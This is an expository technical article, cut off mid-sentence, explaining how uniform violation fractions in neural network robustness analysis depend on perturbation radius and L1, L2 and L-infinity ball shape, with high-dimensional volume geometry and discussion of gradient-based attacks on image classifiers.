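# How Uniform Violation Fractions Depend on Perturbation Radius and Norm-Ball Shape

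## What is a uniform violation fraction?

A uniform violation fraction is the share of a region around an input, measured by volume, on which a neural network violates a specified property. The input is usually an image, the region is a ball of a chosen radius around it, and the property is usually that the network keeps the label it gave the original input. If the label changes on 2% of the ball, the violation fraction is 0.02. "Uniform" means that equal volumes count equally, so the fraction is also the probability that a point drawn uniformly at random from the ball violates the property. Researchers use the fraction to describe how widely a network fails near an input, whereas ordinary verification determines only whether it fails anywhere in the region.

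### Images as points

A computer stores an image as a list of d numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in d-dimensional space. MNIST's handwritten digits have 28 by 28 grey pixels, so d = 784. CIFAR-10's photographs have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, d = 150,528. With each value scaled to run from 0 to 1, a slight change to the image moves the point a short distance.

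A classifier is a function that takes such a point and returns a label. The labels divide the space into regions, and the surface where two regions meet is a decision boundary. The boundary distance D is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the input to the nearest point on that surface.

A property is a requirement on the network's output, and the violating set V contains every input on which the network breaks it. If the requirement is that the label stays the same, V is every input beyond the decision boundary. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) write the property as a function s(x) that is zero or positive exactly where the network fails. For the label property, s(x) is the network's highest score for any other label minus its score for the original label. The same method works for properties unrelated to images,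 and one of their examples is ACAS Xu, a benchmark in which a network advises an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft. There, V contains the situations in which bad advice leads to a collision.

### Three norms and the shapes of their balls

To say which inputs count as near, one needs a measure of the size of a change. Write the change as δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d), one number per coordinate. Three measures, or norms, are common:

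- L1 adds up the absolute changes: |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|.
- L2 is Euclidean length: √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).
- L-infinity is the largest single change: max |δᵢ|.

A norm ball of radius ε is the set of all points whose distance from the input, in the chosen norm, is at most ε. In two dimensions, the L1 ball is a diamond, the L2 ball is a disc, and the L-infinity ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes. At equal radius, the diamond fits inside the disc and the disc inside the square, with areas 2ε², πε² and 4ε². The L-infinity ball is a box in any number of dimensions, because each coordinate may change by up to ε independently of the others. It is the most common shape in work on images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a box of radius 8/255 as the most common choice for CIFAR.

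The same change can be small in one norm and large in another. Suppose an image has 3,072 coordinates and the decision boundary near it is flat, at L2 distance D = 0.05. If the shortest step to the boundary changes every coordinate equally, each one moves by 0.05/√3,072, or about 0.0009, which is the step's L-infinity size. Its L2 size is 0.05 and its L1 size is about 2.77. If the shortest step changes a single coordinate instead, all three sizes are 0.05. The worst-case radius, the smallest radius at which the ball contains any violating point, therefore depends on the norm and the boundary's orientation, even when D is fixed. For the L-infinity ball, it is about 0.0009 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

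### The fraction beside the yes-or-no question

Write B(ε) for the norm ball of radius ε around the input. The violation fraction is

F(ε) = volume of (V ∩ B(ε)) / volume of B(ε),

where V ∩ B(ε) is the part of the violating set that lies inside the ball.

Ordinary verification instead uses the same two sets to decide whether the property holds for every input in a region, which is the standard form of the problem given in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). In practice, a verifier searches for a counterexample. It returns SAT if one exists and UNSAT, which amounts to a proof of the property, if none does. This remains the standard format of the field's annual competition. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a tool earns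 ten points for a correct proof, ten for a valid counterexample and nothing if it reaches no answer in time. Because one counterexample is enough for SAT, a network that fails in a tiny corner of the ball gets the same verdict as one that fails on half of it.

An UNSAT answer means that V ∩ B(ε) is empty, so F(ε) = 0. The converse can fail, because a set can contain points and still have no volume. For example, if points on the boundary count as failures, a disc that just touches a straight boundary contains a failure, but F(ε) = 0. If a continuous network fails outright at some point in the ball, rather than merely tying between two labels, it also fails in a small neighbourhood of that point, so F(ε) is positive. It may still be far too small for sampling to find a failure.

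Webb and colleagues proposed measuring the probability of violation because they saw two defects in asking only whether a counterexample exists. Finding one doesn't show how robust the network is, and if none exists, proving that for a large network can take more computation than anyone has. Their example is a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network is unlikely to be perfect, and would be hard to prove perfect if it were, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether it is safe enough to deploy. They argue that most applications tolerate some risk, so it suffices to show that the probability of violation is below a threshold.

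*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) adds a practical reason for computing the fraction. When someone is choosing between two networks that both have counterexamples, a verifier returns SAT for both, but the fractions show which one violates the property more often. In the paper's small example, a network with two inputs, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, should never output a negative number, but it does so at 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points (87.7%). A verifier would return SAT for this network, as it would if only one point violated the property.

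Ranking classifiers by violation fraction need not give the same order as ranking them by distance to the nearest failure. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) compares two classifiers around one input. The first has its nearest violating point further away, but most of the ball lies on the wrong side of its boundary. The second has a closer failure but a smaller violating share. Which is better depends on where the perturbations come from. Randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many randomly perturbed copies of an input and returns the most frequent label, works better with the second. But an attacker who can search for the nearest failure would also prefer the second, because its nearest failure is closer. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the closest counterexample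 may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

### One quantity under several names

The literature has no settled name for F, and some authors report its complement. Webb and colleagues define the general form as an integral,

I = ∫ 1{s(x) ≥ 0} p(x) dx,

where the indicator 1{…} equals 1 on violating inputs and 0 elsewhere, and p, the input model, is a probability density over inputs. If p is constant on the norm ball and zero outside it, I is exactly F(ε). *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) calls the integral "probabilistic vulnerability" and calls its complement probabilistic robustness, which under uniform sampling is 1 − F(ε).

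Probabilistic robustness is now the more common term, but its definitions differ. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) counts a perturbed input as a success if the network gives it the same label as the original input, while *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires the true label. The two definitions agree when the network classifies the original correctly, but when it misclassifies the original and the ball is small enough that the predicted label never changes, the first gives a violation fraction of 0 and the second gives 1.

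F can also be estimated by counting. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) presents NPAQ, a tool for networks whose inputs are strings of bits. NPAQ estimates how many inputs satisfy a logical formula, such as "differs from this image in at most k bits and gets a different label". Dividing that count by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of bits, gives a probability over all possible inputs. F requires dividing by the number of strings in the ball instead, which can be far smaller. For a 100-bit input, 5,051 strings lie within two flips, including the input itself, out of about 10³⁰ strings in total.

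PROVERO, the tool in the 2020 paper by Baluta, Chua and colleagues, tests by sampling whether the fraction of violating inputs, which they call adversarial density, is at most a threshold θ. The user chooses θ, a margin of error around it, and a permitted probability of a wrong answer.

A third formulation is based on the volume of a preimage, the set of inputs that receive a given label. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) approximates that set from the inside with polytopes (solids with flat faces). It defines a quantitative property by an input region, a set of acceptable outputs and a proportion p. The network satisfies the property if the inputs with acceptable outputs fill at least p of the region's volume, or equivalently if F ≤ 1 − p. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the longer version of the paper, uses a running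 example in which a network takes a vehicle's two position coordinates as input and picks one of four parking lots. With p = 0.9, it must pick the first lot on at least 90% of the unit square that the lot occupies. That square is a box of radius 0.5 around its centre.

All these definitions need a rule for weighting inputs, and the uniform rule is a convention. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that the uniform and Gaussian distributions common in this literature are only illustrations. Assessors are supposed to justify a distribution for their application, but often can't. The paper proposes taking the lowest probabilistic robustness over a set of admissible distributions. If the set is unrestricted, a distribution can put all its probability on a single counterexample, and the measure reduces to the yes-or-no answer of ordinary verification.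 Uniform weighting is simple and reproducible, but real disturbances, such as sensor noise or blur, may not be spread evenly through a norm ball.

### What belongs to the network and what does not

F(ε) depends on the violating set V, the radius, and the shape of the ball. The network, the property, and the input together determine V, while the analyst chooses the radius and the shape.

A two-dimensional example is enough to show the effect. The image has two grey pixels, both at 0.5, and the classifier changes its label once the first pixel exceeds 0.6. The decision boundary is a vertical line at distance D = 0.1, and V is the region to its right. We measure F with a box and with a disc, each at radius 0.2 and at radius 0.4. All four balls stay within the permitted range of 0 to 1.

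The box of radius 0.2 has sides of 0.4 and an area of 0.16. Its violating part is a strip 0.1 wide and 0.4 high, with area 0.04, so F is 25%. At radius 0.4 the strip is 0.3 wide and 0.8 high in a box of area 0.64, and F is 37.5%. For the disc, the violating part is the segment that the line cuts off, whose area is

ε² arccos(D/ε) − D√(ε² − D²).

At radius 0.2, this area is 0.0419 − 0.0173 = 0.0246, out of a disc of area 0.1257. At radius 0.4, it is 0.2109 − 0.0387 = 0.1722, out of 0.5027.

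| Ball | Radius ε | Area of ball | Violating area | F(ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc (L2) | 0.2 | 0.1257 | 0.0246 | 19.6% |
| Box (L-infinity) | 0.2 | 0.1600 | 0.0400 | 25.0% |
| Disc (L2) | 0.4 | 0.5027 | 0.1722 | 34.3% |
| Box (L-infinity) | 0.4 | 0.6400 | 0.2400 | 37.5% |

All four fractions are correct, even though they describe the same classifier, image and boundary. At equal radius, the box gives a higher fraction than the disc because it keeps its full height up to its far edge, while the disc narrows to a point there. A reader who saw 19.6% in one paper and 37.5% in another might well conclude that the second network was about half as robust as the first, when the two networks were the same.

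F can fall as the radius grows. Enlarging the ball can only add violating points, which is why the counts that Baluta and colleagues obtain with NPAQ never fall as they permit more flipped bits. But the ball's volume grows too. If the straight boundary is replaced with a pocket of failures of area 0.01 inside the smaller box, F is 6.3% for the box of radius 0.2 and 1.6% for the box of radius 0.4, even though both boxes contain the same failures.

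## How does a ball's volume depend on its radius?

In the pocket example, doubling the radius of the box cut the violation fraction to a quarter because it quadrupled the box's area. The image in that example has two coordinates. With d coordinates, doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 2ᵈ, which is a 925-digit number for a CIFAR-10 image.

### The power law

Every norm scales with the change it measures: making a change δ three times as large makes its norm three times as large. Stretching the ball of radius 1 by a factor of ε in every direction, with the input held fixed, therefore gives exactly the ball of radius ε. To see what this does to the volume, imagine the original ball filled with tiny cubes of side h, each with volume hᵈ. After the stretch, each cube has side εh and volume εᵈhᵈ. The volume of every cube has grown by the same factor, so the volume of the whole ball has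 too:

volume of B(ε) = C · εᵈ,

where C is the volume of the ball of radius 1.

Only C depends on the norm. The formula in Prochno, Thäle and Turchi (2018), *Geometry of ℓₚⁿ-balls*, gives C = 2ᵈ for the box, π^(d/2)/Γ(1 + d/2) for the L2 ball (Γ extends the factorial to fractions) and 2ᵈ/d! for the L1 ball. With d = 2 these are 4, π and 2, which match the areas given earlier. When two balls have the same norm, C cancels and the ratio of their volumes is (ε₂/ε₁)ᵈ, provided the permitted pixel range doesn't cut off part of either ball.

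For a CIFAR-10 image, doubling the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 multiplies the ball's volume by 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. Even a 1% increase multiplies it by about 2 × 10¹³.

The law applies to any high-dimensional region that scales this way. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses it for a cube that encloses a network's possible outputs, which have 768 coordinates, and notes that modest changes in radius compound into large changes in volume. Shrinking this cube's radius by 10% divides its volume by about 10³⁵.

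### Nearly all the volume is near the surface

The same law describes how volume is spread within a single ball. The inner ball with 99% of the radius holds 0.99ᵈ of the volume, which is 98% in two dimensions but almost zero in the high dimensions of images.

| Dimension d | Doubling the radius multiplies the volume by | Share of volume within 99% of the radius | Thickness of the outer layer that holds half the volume |
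|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 29% of the radius |
| 784 (MNIST) | 10²³⁶ | 4 in 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 10⁹²⁵ | 4 in 10¹⁴ | 0.02% |
| 150,528 (224 by 224, colour) | 10⁴⁵³¹³ | 10⁻⁶⁵⁷ | 0.0005% |

For a CIFAR-10 box of radius 8/255, the outer layer that holds half the volume is thinner than 1/500 of a step on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. "Near the surface" refers to distance in the ball's own norm, so a point in a box is near the surface when at least one coordinate is close to its limit, even if most of the others are far from theirs.

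In a d-dimensional ball of radius ε, an outer layer of thickness γ holds 1 − (1 − γ/ε)ᵈ of the volume, which is close to 1 − e^(−dγ/ε) when the layer is thin. A layer of thickness ε/d therefore holds about 63% of the volume, and one five times as thick holds over 99%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses this formula to replace the ball with its surface in a proof about random perturbations.

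Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, use the same geometry to criticise the worst-case radius. Suppose the largest violation-free ball around an image sits inside a safe region that extends slightly further in every direction. In high dimensions, nearly all of that region lies outside the ball, so the worst-case radius ignores most of the safe inputs. They propose instead the largest ball in which the violating share stays below a tolerance (the ε in their title is this tolerance, not a radius). But the violating share of a ball depends almost entirely on its outermost layer, so violations closer to the image barely affect their measure.

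Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a sampling method in *ProCerDCL* for checking whether a network's predictions stay the same after compilation, which translates the network into faster code. They also use it to search for the largest radius at which at most about 1% of random perturbations change the label. The radii they found were several times the size of the perturbations an attack needed to change the label. One reason they give is that nearly all the sampled perturbations have a size close to the radius ε and point in random directions, whereas an attacker chooses the direction.

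### The fraction as an average over shells

The power law also gives an exact formula for F. Let t be a point's distance from the input as a share of ε, so that t runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the surface. The points up to t form a ball of radius tε, which holds tᵈ of the volume. A thin shell at t, of thickness Δt, therefore holds about d·tᵈ⁻¹·Δt of it. The violating share of that shell is the shell fraction s(tε). Adding up the shells gives

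F(ε) = ∫₀¹ s(tε) · d·tᵈ⁻¹ dt.

So F is a weighted average of the shell fractions, with weight d·tᵈ⁻¹. For a CIFAR-10 image, the shell at t = 0.99 has about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ times the weight of the shell at the surface.

Prochno and colleagues state the result behind this formula as a method for sampling uniformly from the ball. The method is to draw a random point on the surface, draw a number U uniformly between 0 and 1, and move the point inwards until its distance from the centre is U^(1/d) times the radius. With d = 3,072, even U = 0.001 leaves the point at 99.8% of the radius. The method works for every Lp norm if the probability of drawing from a patch of the surface is proportional to the volume of the sector joining that patch to the centre. For L1, L2 and L-infinity, this is the same as weighting by surface area.

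Some papers measure the shell fraction s instead of the ball fraction F. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness to random noise as the largest radius at which points drawn from the surface of an L2 ball keep their label with high probability. On images, s and F are usually close. If s grows as the k-th power of the radius, the integral gives F = s·d/(d + k), so at d = 3,072 and k = 10, F is 99.7% of s. The two differ substantially only when s changes so steeply that k is comparable to d.

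To see how F responds to the radius, substitute r = tε in the integral and multiply both sides by εᵈ:

εᵈ F(ε) = d ∫₀^ε rᵈ⁻¹ s(r) dr.

Differentiating with respect to ε, and assuming that s is continuous there, gives

d·εᵈ⁻¹ F(ε) + εᵈ F′(ε) = d·εᵈ⁻¹ s(ε),

and therefore

F′(ε) = (d/ε)(s(ε) − F(ε)).

F behaves like a running average. It rises when the newest shell has a higher violating share than the ball so far, and falls when the share is lower. The factor d/ε makes this adjustment extremely fast on images. If s stays constant beyond some radius ε₁, the gap between F and s shrinks in proportion to (ε₁/ε)ᵈ. For a CIFAR-10 image, a 1% increase in radius reduces the gap to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its original size, regardless of how the network behaves closer to the input.

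This dependence on radius helps explain an experiment by Webb and colleagues, who trained an MNIST network to resist perturbations in a box whose radius they raised gradually from 0.01 to 0.1. They tracked the violation fraction at radii 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.1 the fraction was negligible for most images even before this training. At 0.2 it fell during training, but at 0.3 it started to rise after about 20 passes through the training data. The fractions at 0.2 and 0.3 can move in opposite directions because the smaller box holds only about 10⁻¹³⁸ of the larger box's volume, so the two fractions describe almost entirely different inputs.

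### When a larger ball has a smaller fraction

By the derivative formula, the violation fraction falls wherever s(ε) is below F(ε), even though the violating volume never shrinks.

Li and colleagues give an example with one coordinate, where the input is 0 and the network fails wherever |x| is more than 1 and at most 2. F is zero up to radius 1, reaches 50% at radius 2, and falls to 5% by radius 20. Someone who tolerates 10% would therefore accept any radius up to about 1.11, reject those between 1.11 and 10, and accept any radius from 10 upwards. Their search doubles the radius until a test does not pass and then narrows the interval, which works properly only if F rises with the radius. They therefore report the largest tested radius that passed, without claiming that every smaller radius would pass.

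Huang and colleagues also use a binary search. They assume that the number of violating inputs increases with the radius, which they say is usually true but hasn't been rigorously proven. The number never falls as the radius grows, but the search relies on the share of violating inputs rising, which isn't guaranteed.

Huang and colleagues' own data include exceptions among images that the network misclassifies. They define violations by the true label, so F is 1 in a small enough ball around such an image. Yet F was below 0.01 for 4.18% of the CIFAR-10 images misclassified by RegNetX, an image classifier, in a box of radius 52.86 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.21 on the 0 to 1 scale. They note that binary search isn't valid around such images and recommend fixing the radius in advance.

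Two simple violating sets show how differently F can behave. In one, V is a cone with its tip at the input: if a perturbation causes a violation, so does every perturbation in the same direction, however large or small. Every shell then has the same violating share c, and F(ε) = c at every radius. An input lying exactly on a flat decision boundary is an example, with c = 1/2. The violating volume grows as εᵈ, but so does the ball. If the tip of the cone is missing, so that violations begin only at radius r₀, then beyond r₀

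F(ε) = c(1 − (r₀/ε)ᵈ).

For a CIFAR-10 image, this is practically equal to c once ε is 1% larger than r₀.

In the other, V lies entirely inside a ball of radius ε₀ around the input. Beyond ε₀ the violating volume stays the same while the ball keeps growing, so

F(ε) = (ε₀/ε)ᵈ F(ε₀),

which falls as ε⁻ᵈ. Suppose a network gets a CIFAR-10 image wrong, along with every perturbation of it up to 4/255 in a box, and gets everything outside that box right. At radius 4/255 the violation fraction is 1. At radius 8/255 it is about 10⁻⁹²⁵, and no feasible amount of sampling would find a failure, even though the unperturbed image is itself one.

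### What one radius implies about another

Some relation between the fractions at two radii must hold for every network, because the smaller ball lies inside the larger one. Take ε₁ < ε₂. The violating volume in the larger ball is at least the violating volume in the smaller one, so C·ε₂ᵈ F(ε₂) ≥ C·ε₁ᵈ F(ε₁), and

F(ε₂) ≥ (ε₁/ε₂)ᵈ F(ε₁).

The same argument applied to the inputs that satisfy the property gives the upper bound F(ε₂) ≤ 1 − (ε₁/ε₂)ᵈ(1 − F(ε₁)). No tighter bound holds for all networks, because the fraction at ε₁ does not restrict how much of the region between the two radii V fills, which could be anything from none to all of it.

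In two dimensions, if F is 25% at radius 0.2, it must lie between 6.25% and 81.25% at radius 0.4. For a CIFAR-10 image, with radii of 4/255 and 8/255, the lower bound on F(8/255) is about 10⁻⁹²⁵ times F(4/255), and the upper bound is below 1 by at most about 10⁻⁹²⁵. Any fraction that an experiment could distinguish from 0 or 1 therefore remains possible. For these images, the bound is informative only when the radii are almost identical. If F is 50% at one radius, then at a radius 0.01% larger it lies between about 37% and 63%.

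The bound is just as weak when inferring from a larger ball to a smaller one. If a verifier proves that a ball contains no violations, the proof covers every smaller ball, but a low violation fraction in one ball doesn't guarantee a low fraction in smaller ones. Guaranteeing a fraction of at most 1% at radius 4/255 from a measurement at 8/255 would require showing that the fraction at 8/255 is below about 10⁻⁹²⁷. Li and colleagues therefore treat each radius as a separate distribution of inputs, and a passed test as applying only to the ball tested.

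### The power applies to the denominator

It is easy to conclude from the power law that the violation fraction itself changes as εᵈ or ε⁻ᵈ. But εᵈ describes only the denominator of F, and the numerator usually changes with the radius too:

F(ε₂)/F(ε₁) = (growth of the violating volume) / (ε₂/ε₁)ᵈ.

F falls by the full power only if V stays fixed and the smaller ball already contains all of it, so that the violating volume doesn't grow. F also can't rise by the full power for long, because it can't exceed 1. In the running example, the image has a flat boundary at L2 distance 0.05, and V is unbounded because it includes everything beyond that boundary. The violating volume grows faster than the L2 ball, so F rises with the radius.

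Trained classifiers can also be far from the pure power law. When Li and colleagues raised the tolerated fraction from 0.5% to 5% for a CIFAR-10 network, the median L2 radius that passed rose from 5.80 to 7.40 in the network's rescaled pixel units. The tolerated fraction grew by a factor of ten, while the ball's volume grew by a factor of about 10³²⁵. Huang and colleagues found something similar with boxes. For ResNet18, the average radius was 59.47 on the 0 to 255 scale at a tolerance of 1% and 73.49 at 20%. The tolerated fraction grew by a factor of twenty, while the box's volume grew by a factor of about 10²⁸². These radii are medians and averages over many images, so the comparison is rough for any single image, but in both cases the violating volume must have grown at nearly the same rate as the ball's volume.

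## Where does the volume of an L-infinity box lie?

Nearly all of a box's volume lies close to its surface, but some parts of that surface are much further from the input than others. At the centre of a face, one coordinate has changed by ε and the rest haven't changed, so the Euclidean distance from the input is ε. At a vertex, every coordinate has changed by ε, so the distance is ε√d, or about 55ε for a CIFAR-10 image. A uniform violation fraction mostly measures the network's behaviour where most of the volume lies, which is somewhere between these extremes.

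### The ball that just fits inside

The largest Euclidean ball that fits inside a box of radius ε also has radius ε, and it touches each face at the centre. Dividing the ball's volume by the box's, with the formulas given earlier, cancels the radius:

share of the box inside the ball = π^(d/2) / (2ᵈ Γ(1 + d/2)).

| Dimension d | Share of the box inside the ball | Distance from the centre to a vertex |
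|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.4ε |
| 3 | 52% | 1.7ε |
| 10 | 0.25% | 3.2ε |
| 784 (MNIST) | 10⁻⁸⁸⁹ | 28ε |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰ | 55ε |
| 150,528 (224 by 224, colour) | 10⁻³⁴²²⁴⁴ | 388ε |

The share falls faster than exponentially as d grows. Adding two coordinates multiplies it by π/(2d + 4), which is 0.39 at d = 2. At d = 3,070, adding two coordinates divides the share by almost 2,000.

If "corner" means any part of the box outside this ball, the corners hold 21% of a square and practically all of an image-sized box. Keith Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, reaches a similar conclusion by measuring how far the cube extends from its centre in each direction. The cube's volume is proportional to the average of that distance raised to the power d, taken over all directions, so the directions in which the cube extends furthest contribute most. A ball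 with the same volume as the cube has a radius of about ε√(2d/(πe)), or 27ε for a CIFAR-10 image. This is much greater than the distance to a face centre, but only about half the distance to a vertex.

### How far out a typical point lies

A uniform point in the box has independent coordinates, each uniform between −ε and ε, so its distance from the centre is easy to work out. The mean square of one coordinate is

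(1/2ε) ∫ x² dx from −ε to ε = ε²/3,

which makes the per-coordinate spread σ equal to ε/√3, or about 0.58ε. Adding up d coordinates gives a mean squared distance of dε²/3, so a typical point lies at a distance of about ε√(d/3).

The actual distance varies very little around this value. The mean fourth power of a coordinate is ε⁴/5, so the variance of its square is ε⁴/5 − ε⁴/9 = 4ε⁴/45, and the variance of the squared distance is d times that. To convert a small spread in the squared distance into a spread in the distance itself, divide by twice the distance:

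√(4dε⁴/45) / (2ε√(d/3)) = ε/√15 ≈ 0.26ε.

In high dimensions, the L2 distance from the centre of the box to a uniformly drawn point has a standard deviation of about 0.26ε, regardless of the dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, the average distance is about 32ε. With ε = 8/255, that is a distance of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.01. A point inside the inscribed L2 ball, which has radius ε, would have to be about 120 standard deviations closer to the centre than average.

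### Corners are not vertices

Almost none of the box's volume is near its vertices, where every coordinate is at its limit, so "in the corners" does not mean "near the vertices". In a uniform point, coordinates change by ε/2 on average, and about a tenth of them are within 10% of their limit. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is roughly 307 of the 3,072. The chance that all 3,072 coordinates are within 10% of their limit is 0.1³⁰⁷², or 10⁻³⁰⁷². That fraction of the volume is divided among 2³⁰⁷² vertices (about 10⁹²⁵), which leaves about 10⁻³⁹⁹⁷ for each.

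A typical point is as far from its nearest vertex as it is from the centre. The nearest vertex has the same signs as the point, so the gap in each coordinate is ε − |δᵢ|, which is uniform between 0 and ε. Its mean square is again ε²/3, so the distance is again about 32ε. A vertex chosen in advance is twice as far away, at about 64ε, because roughly half the signs don't match. The nearest face is only about ε/3,000 away.

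Keith Ball describes the corners as the places where the cube's radius is close to √n, for a cube with ε = 1 in n dimensions. A typical point's distance from the center also grows in proportion to √n, but it is only 58% of a vertex's distance, whatever the dimension.

### Attacks go to the vertices

The difference between corners and vertices matters because the standard attacks on image classifiers search for vertices. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the simplest of these, the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the network's loss, which gives the effect of a small change in each coordinate, and then changes every coordinate by exactly ε in whichever direction increases the loss. The result is a vertex of the box unless some part of the gradient is zero or a pixel reaches the end of its permitted range.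 At ε = 0.25 on MNIST, this single step made a maxout neural network misclassify 89.4% of test images.

For a linear score w·x, the gradient-sign vertex is the exact worst case. It moves the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), and no other point in the box moves it further. In a uniform point, most of the contributions cancel out. A bound in Keith Ball's notes, rescaled to a box of radius ε, says that if w has Euclidean length 1, the chance that a uniform point moves the score by more than s in either direction is at most

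2 exp(−3s²/(2ε²)).

If all the weights are the same size, the vertex that moves the score furthest moves it by ε√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that a point drawn uniformly from the box moves the score at least half as far is below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. Almost all of the box lies close to any hyperplane through its centre, even though almost all of it is far from the centre.

A perturbation at a vertex also needs the right signs to cause harm. A random vertex is 1.7 times as far from the center as a typical point in the box, but its direction is just as random. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on different kinds of perturbed images and then attacked them with the gradient-sign method. The error rate was 86.2% after training on random vertices and 90.4% after training on uniform box noise, so neither helped much. Training on gradient-sign examples reduced it to 17.9%.

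Stronger attacks also usually end up at vertices. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps and moves the point back into the box whenever it leaves. Runs can start from a uniformly random point in the box, as they do in *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports that PGD's solutions lie mostly on vertices. On a CIFAR-10 image, a run with a uniform start therefore typically begins about 32ε from the original and finishes close to 55ε away, in a region that uniform sampling practically never reaches.

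*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that PGD sometimes gets stuck alternating between two points, and that this happened on the surface of the box but never in its interior. The paper suggests this is because most of the box's volume lies near the surface. Volume explains where a random start lands, but probably not where the attack goes next, since PGD doesn't choose its steps by volume. If the steps keep moving a coordinate in the same direction, it will reach its limit no matter how many dimensions the box has.

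Experiments on adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, suggest that the interior of the box matters little for worst-case robustness. Training with one-step gradient-sign attacks can collapse, leaving the network with no robustness, and starting the step from a random point helps prevent this. An earlier explanation was that random starts expose the network to the whole box instead of just its vertices. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation by training with PGD on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and moving every perturbation to a vertex. The resulting networks classified 50.6% of attacked images correctly, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and 0% for one-step training that had collapsed.

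Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own explanation depends on Euclidean length. A random start followed by a gradient-sign step gives a perturbation about as long as one that reaches a vertex of a box of radius 7/255, rather than 8/255, and the linear approximation behind the attack is more accurate for shorter perturbations. When they removed the randomness and reduced the step to 7/255, accuracy under attack was 45.4%, almost the same as the 45.6% with random starts. With the full step and no randomness, it was 36.4%. They stopped all three runs before any collapse. Perturbations that reach the surface of the same box can therefore have quite different effects because their Euclidean lengths differ.

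Vertices also determine the worst-case radius for a flat boundary. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, prove that a growing box first meets such a boundary at a vertex. For the CIFAR-10 image with D = 0.05, if the shortest step changes every coordinate equally, the box meets the boundary at radius 0.0009. A typical uniform point in that box is only 0.029 from the image, so it can't reach the boundary in any direction.

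### What uniform noise looks like in the L2 and L1 balls

The L2 ball has no vertices, and rotating it leaves it unchanged, whereas the box and the L1 ball depend on the choice of coordinate axes. A point drawn uniformly from the L2 ball lies almost exactly at distance ε from the center, and each of its coordinates follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ = ε/√(d + 2), about 0.018ε for a CIFAR-10 image. Every pixel value changes a little and none changes by close to ε, so the noise looks like fine, even grain.

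The vertices of the L1 ball are the points where a single coordinate takes up the whole permitted change. They lie at distance ε from the centre, while the largest Euclidean ball inside has radius only ε/√d. Keith Ball points out that, unlike the cube's volume, the L1 ball's volume lies away from the vertices. A typical point lies about ε√(2/d) from the centre, which is 1.4 times the radius of the inscribed ball. In a box with CIFAR-10's dimension, a typical point lies at 32 times the radius of the box's own inscribed ball.

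The inscribed ball still holds only about 10⁻³⁶⁶ of the L1 ball's volume at d = 3,072. In high dimensions, a ball with a radius slightly below the typical distance from the center contains almost none of the volume, so a tiny share is weak evidence that the volume lies far out. For the box, the typical distance is better evidence.

The three kinds of noise also spread the change differently across the pixels. The figures below are for a point sampled uniformly around a CIFAR-10 image.

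| | Box (L-infinity) | L2 ball | L1 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-coordinate spread σ | 0.58ε | 0.018ε | 0.00046ε |
| Typical Euclidean distance from the centre | 32ε | 1.0ε | 0.026ε |
| Largest change, as a multiple of the average change | 2.0 | 4.6 | 8.4 |
| Share of the total change in the most-changed tenth of coordinates | 19% | 26% | 33% |

Box noise is dense, and all sizes of change up to the limit are equally common. Franceschi and colleagues use it to model quantization error. Rounding a pixel value to the nearest multiple of Δ changes it by at most Δ/2, so the error lies in a box of radius Δ/2. Uniform L1 noise has more small changes than box noise and a few much larger ones. Franceschi and colleagues describe it as sparse and compare it to salt-and-pepper noise, in which scattered pixels turn black or white. The comparison is loose because salt-and-pepper noise leaves most pixels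 untouched, while uniform L1 noise changes all of them, and the most-changed tenth accounts for only a third of the total change.

### How to draw a uniform point

Sampling from the box takes one independent uniform draw per coordinate. Coordinates in the other two balls can't be drawn independently because they share a limited total, so a large change in one leaves less room for the rest. Barthe, Guédon and colleagues (2005) prove in *A probabilistic approach to the geometry of the ℓₚⁿ-ball* that, in these balls, the chance of several coordinates all being large is at most the product of their separate chances.

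The same paper gives an exact recipe for any finite p, where p = 1 is the L1 ball and p = 2 is the L2 ball:

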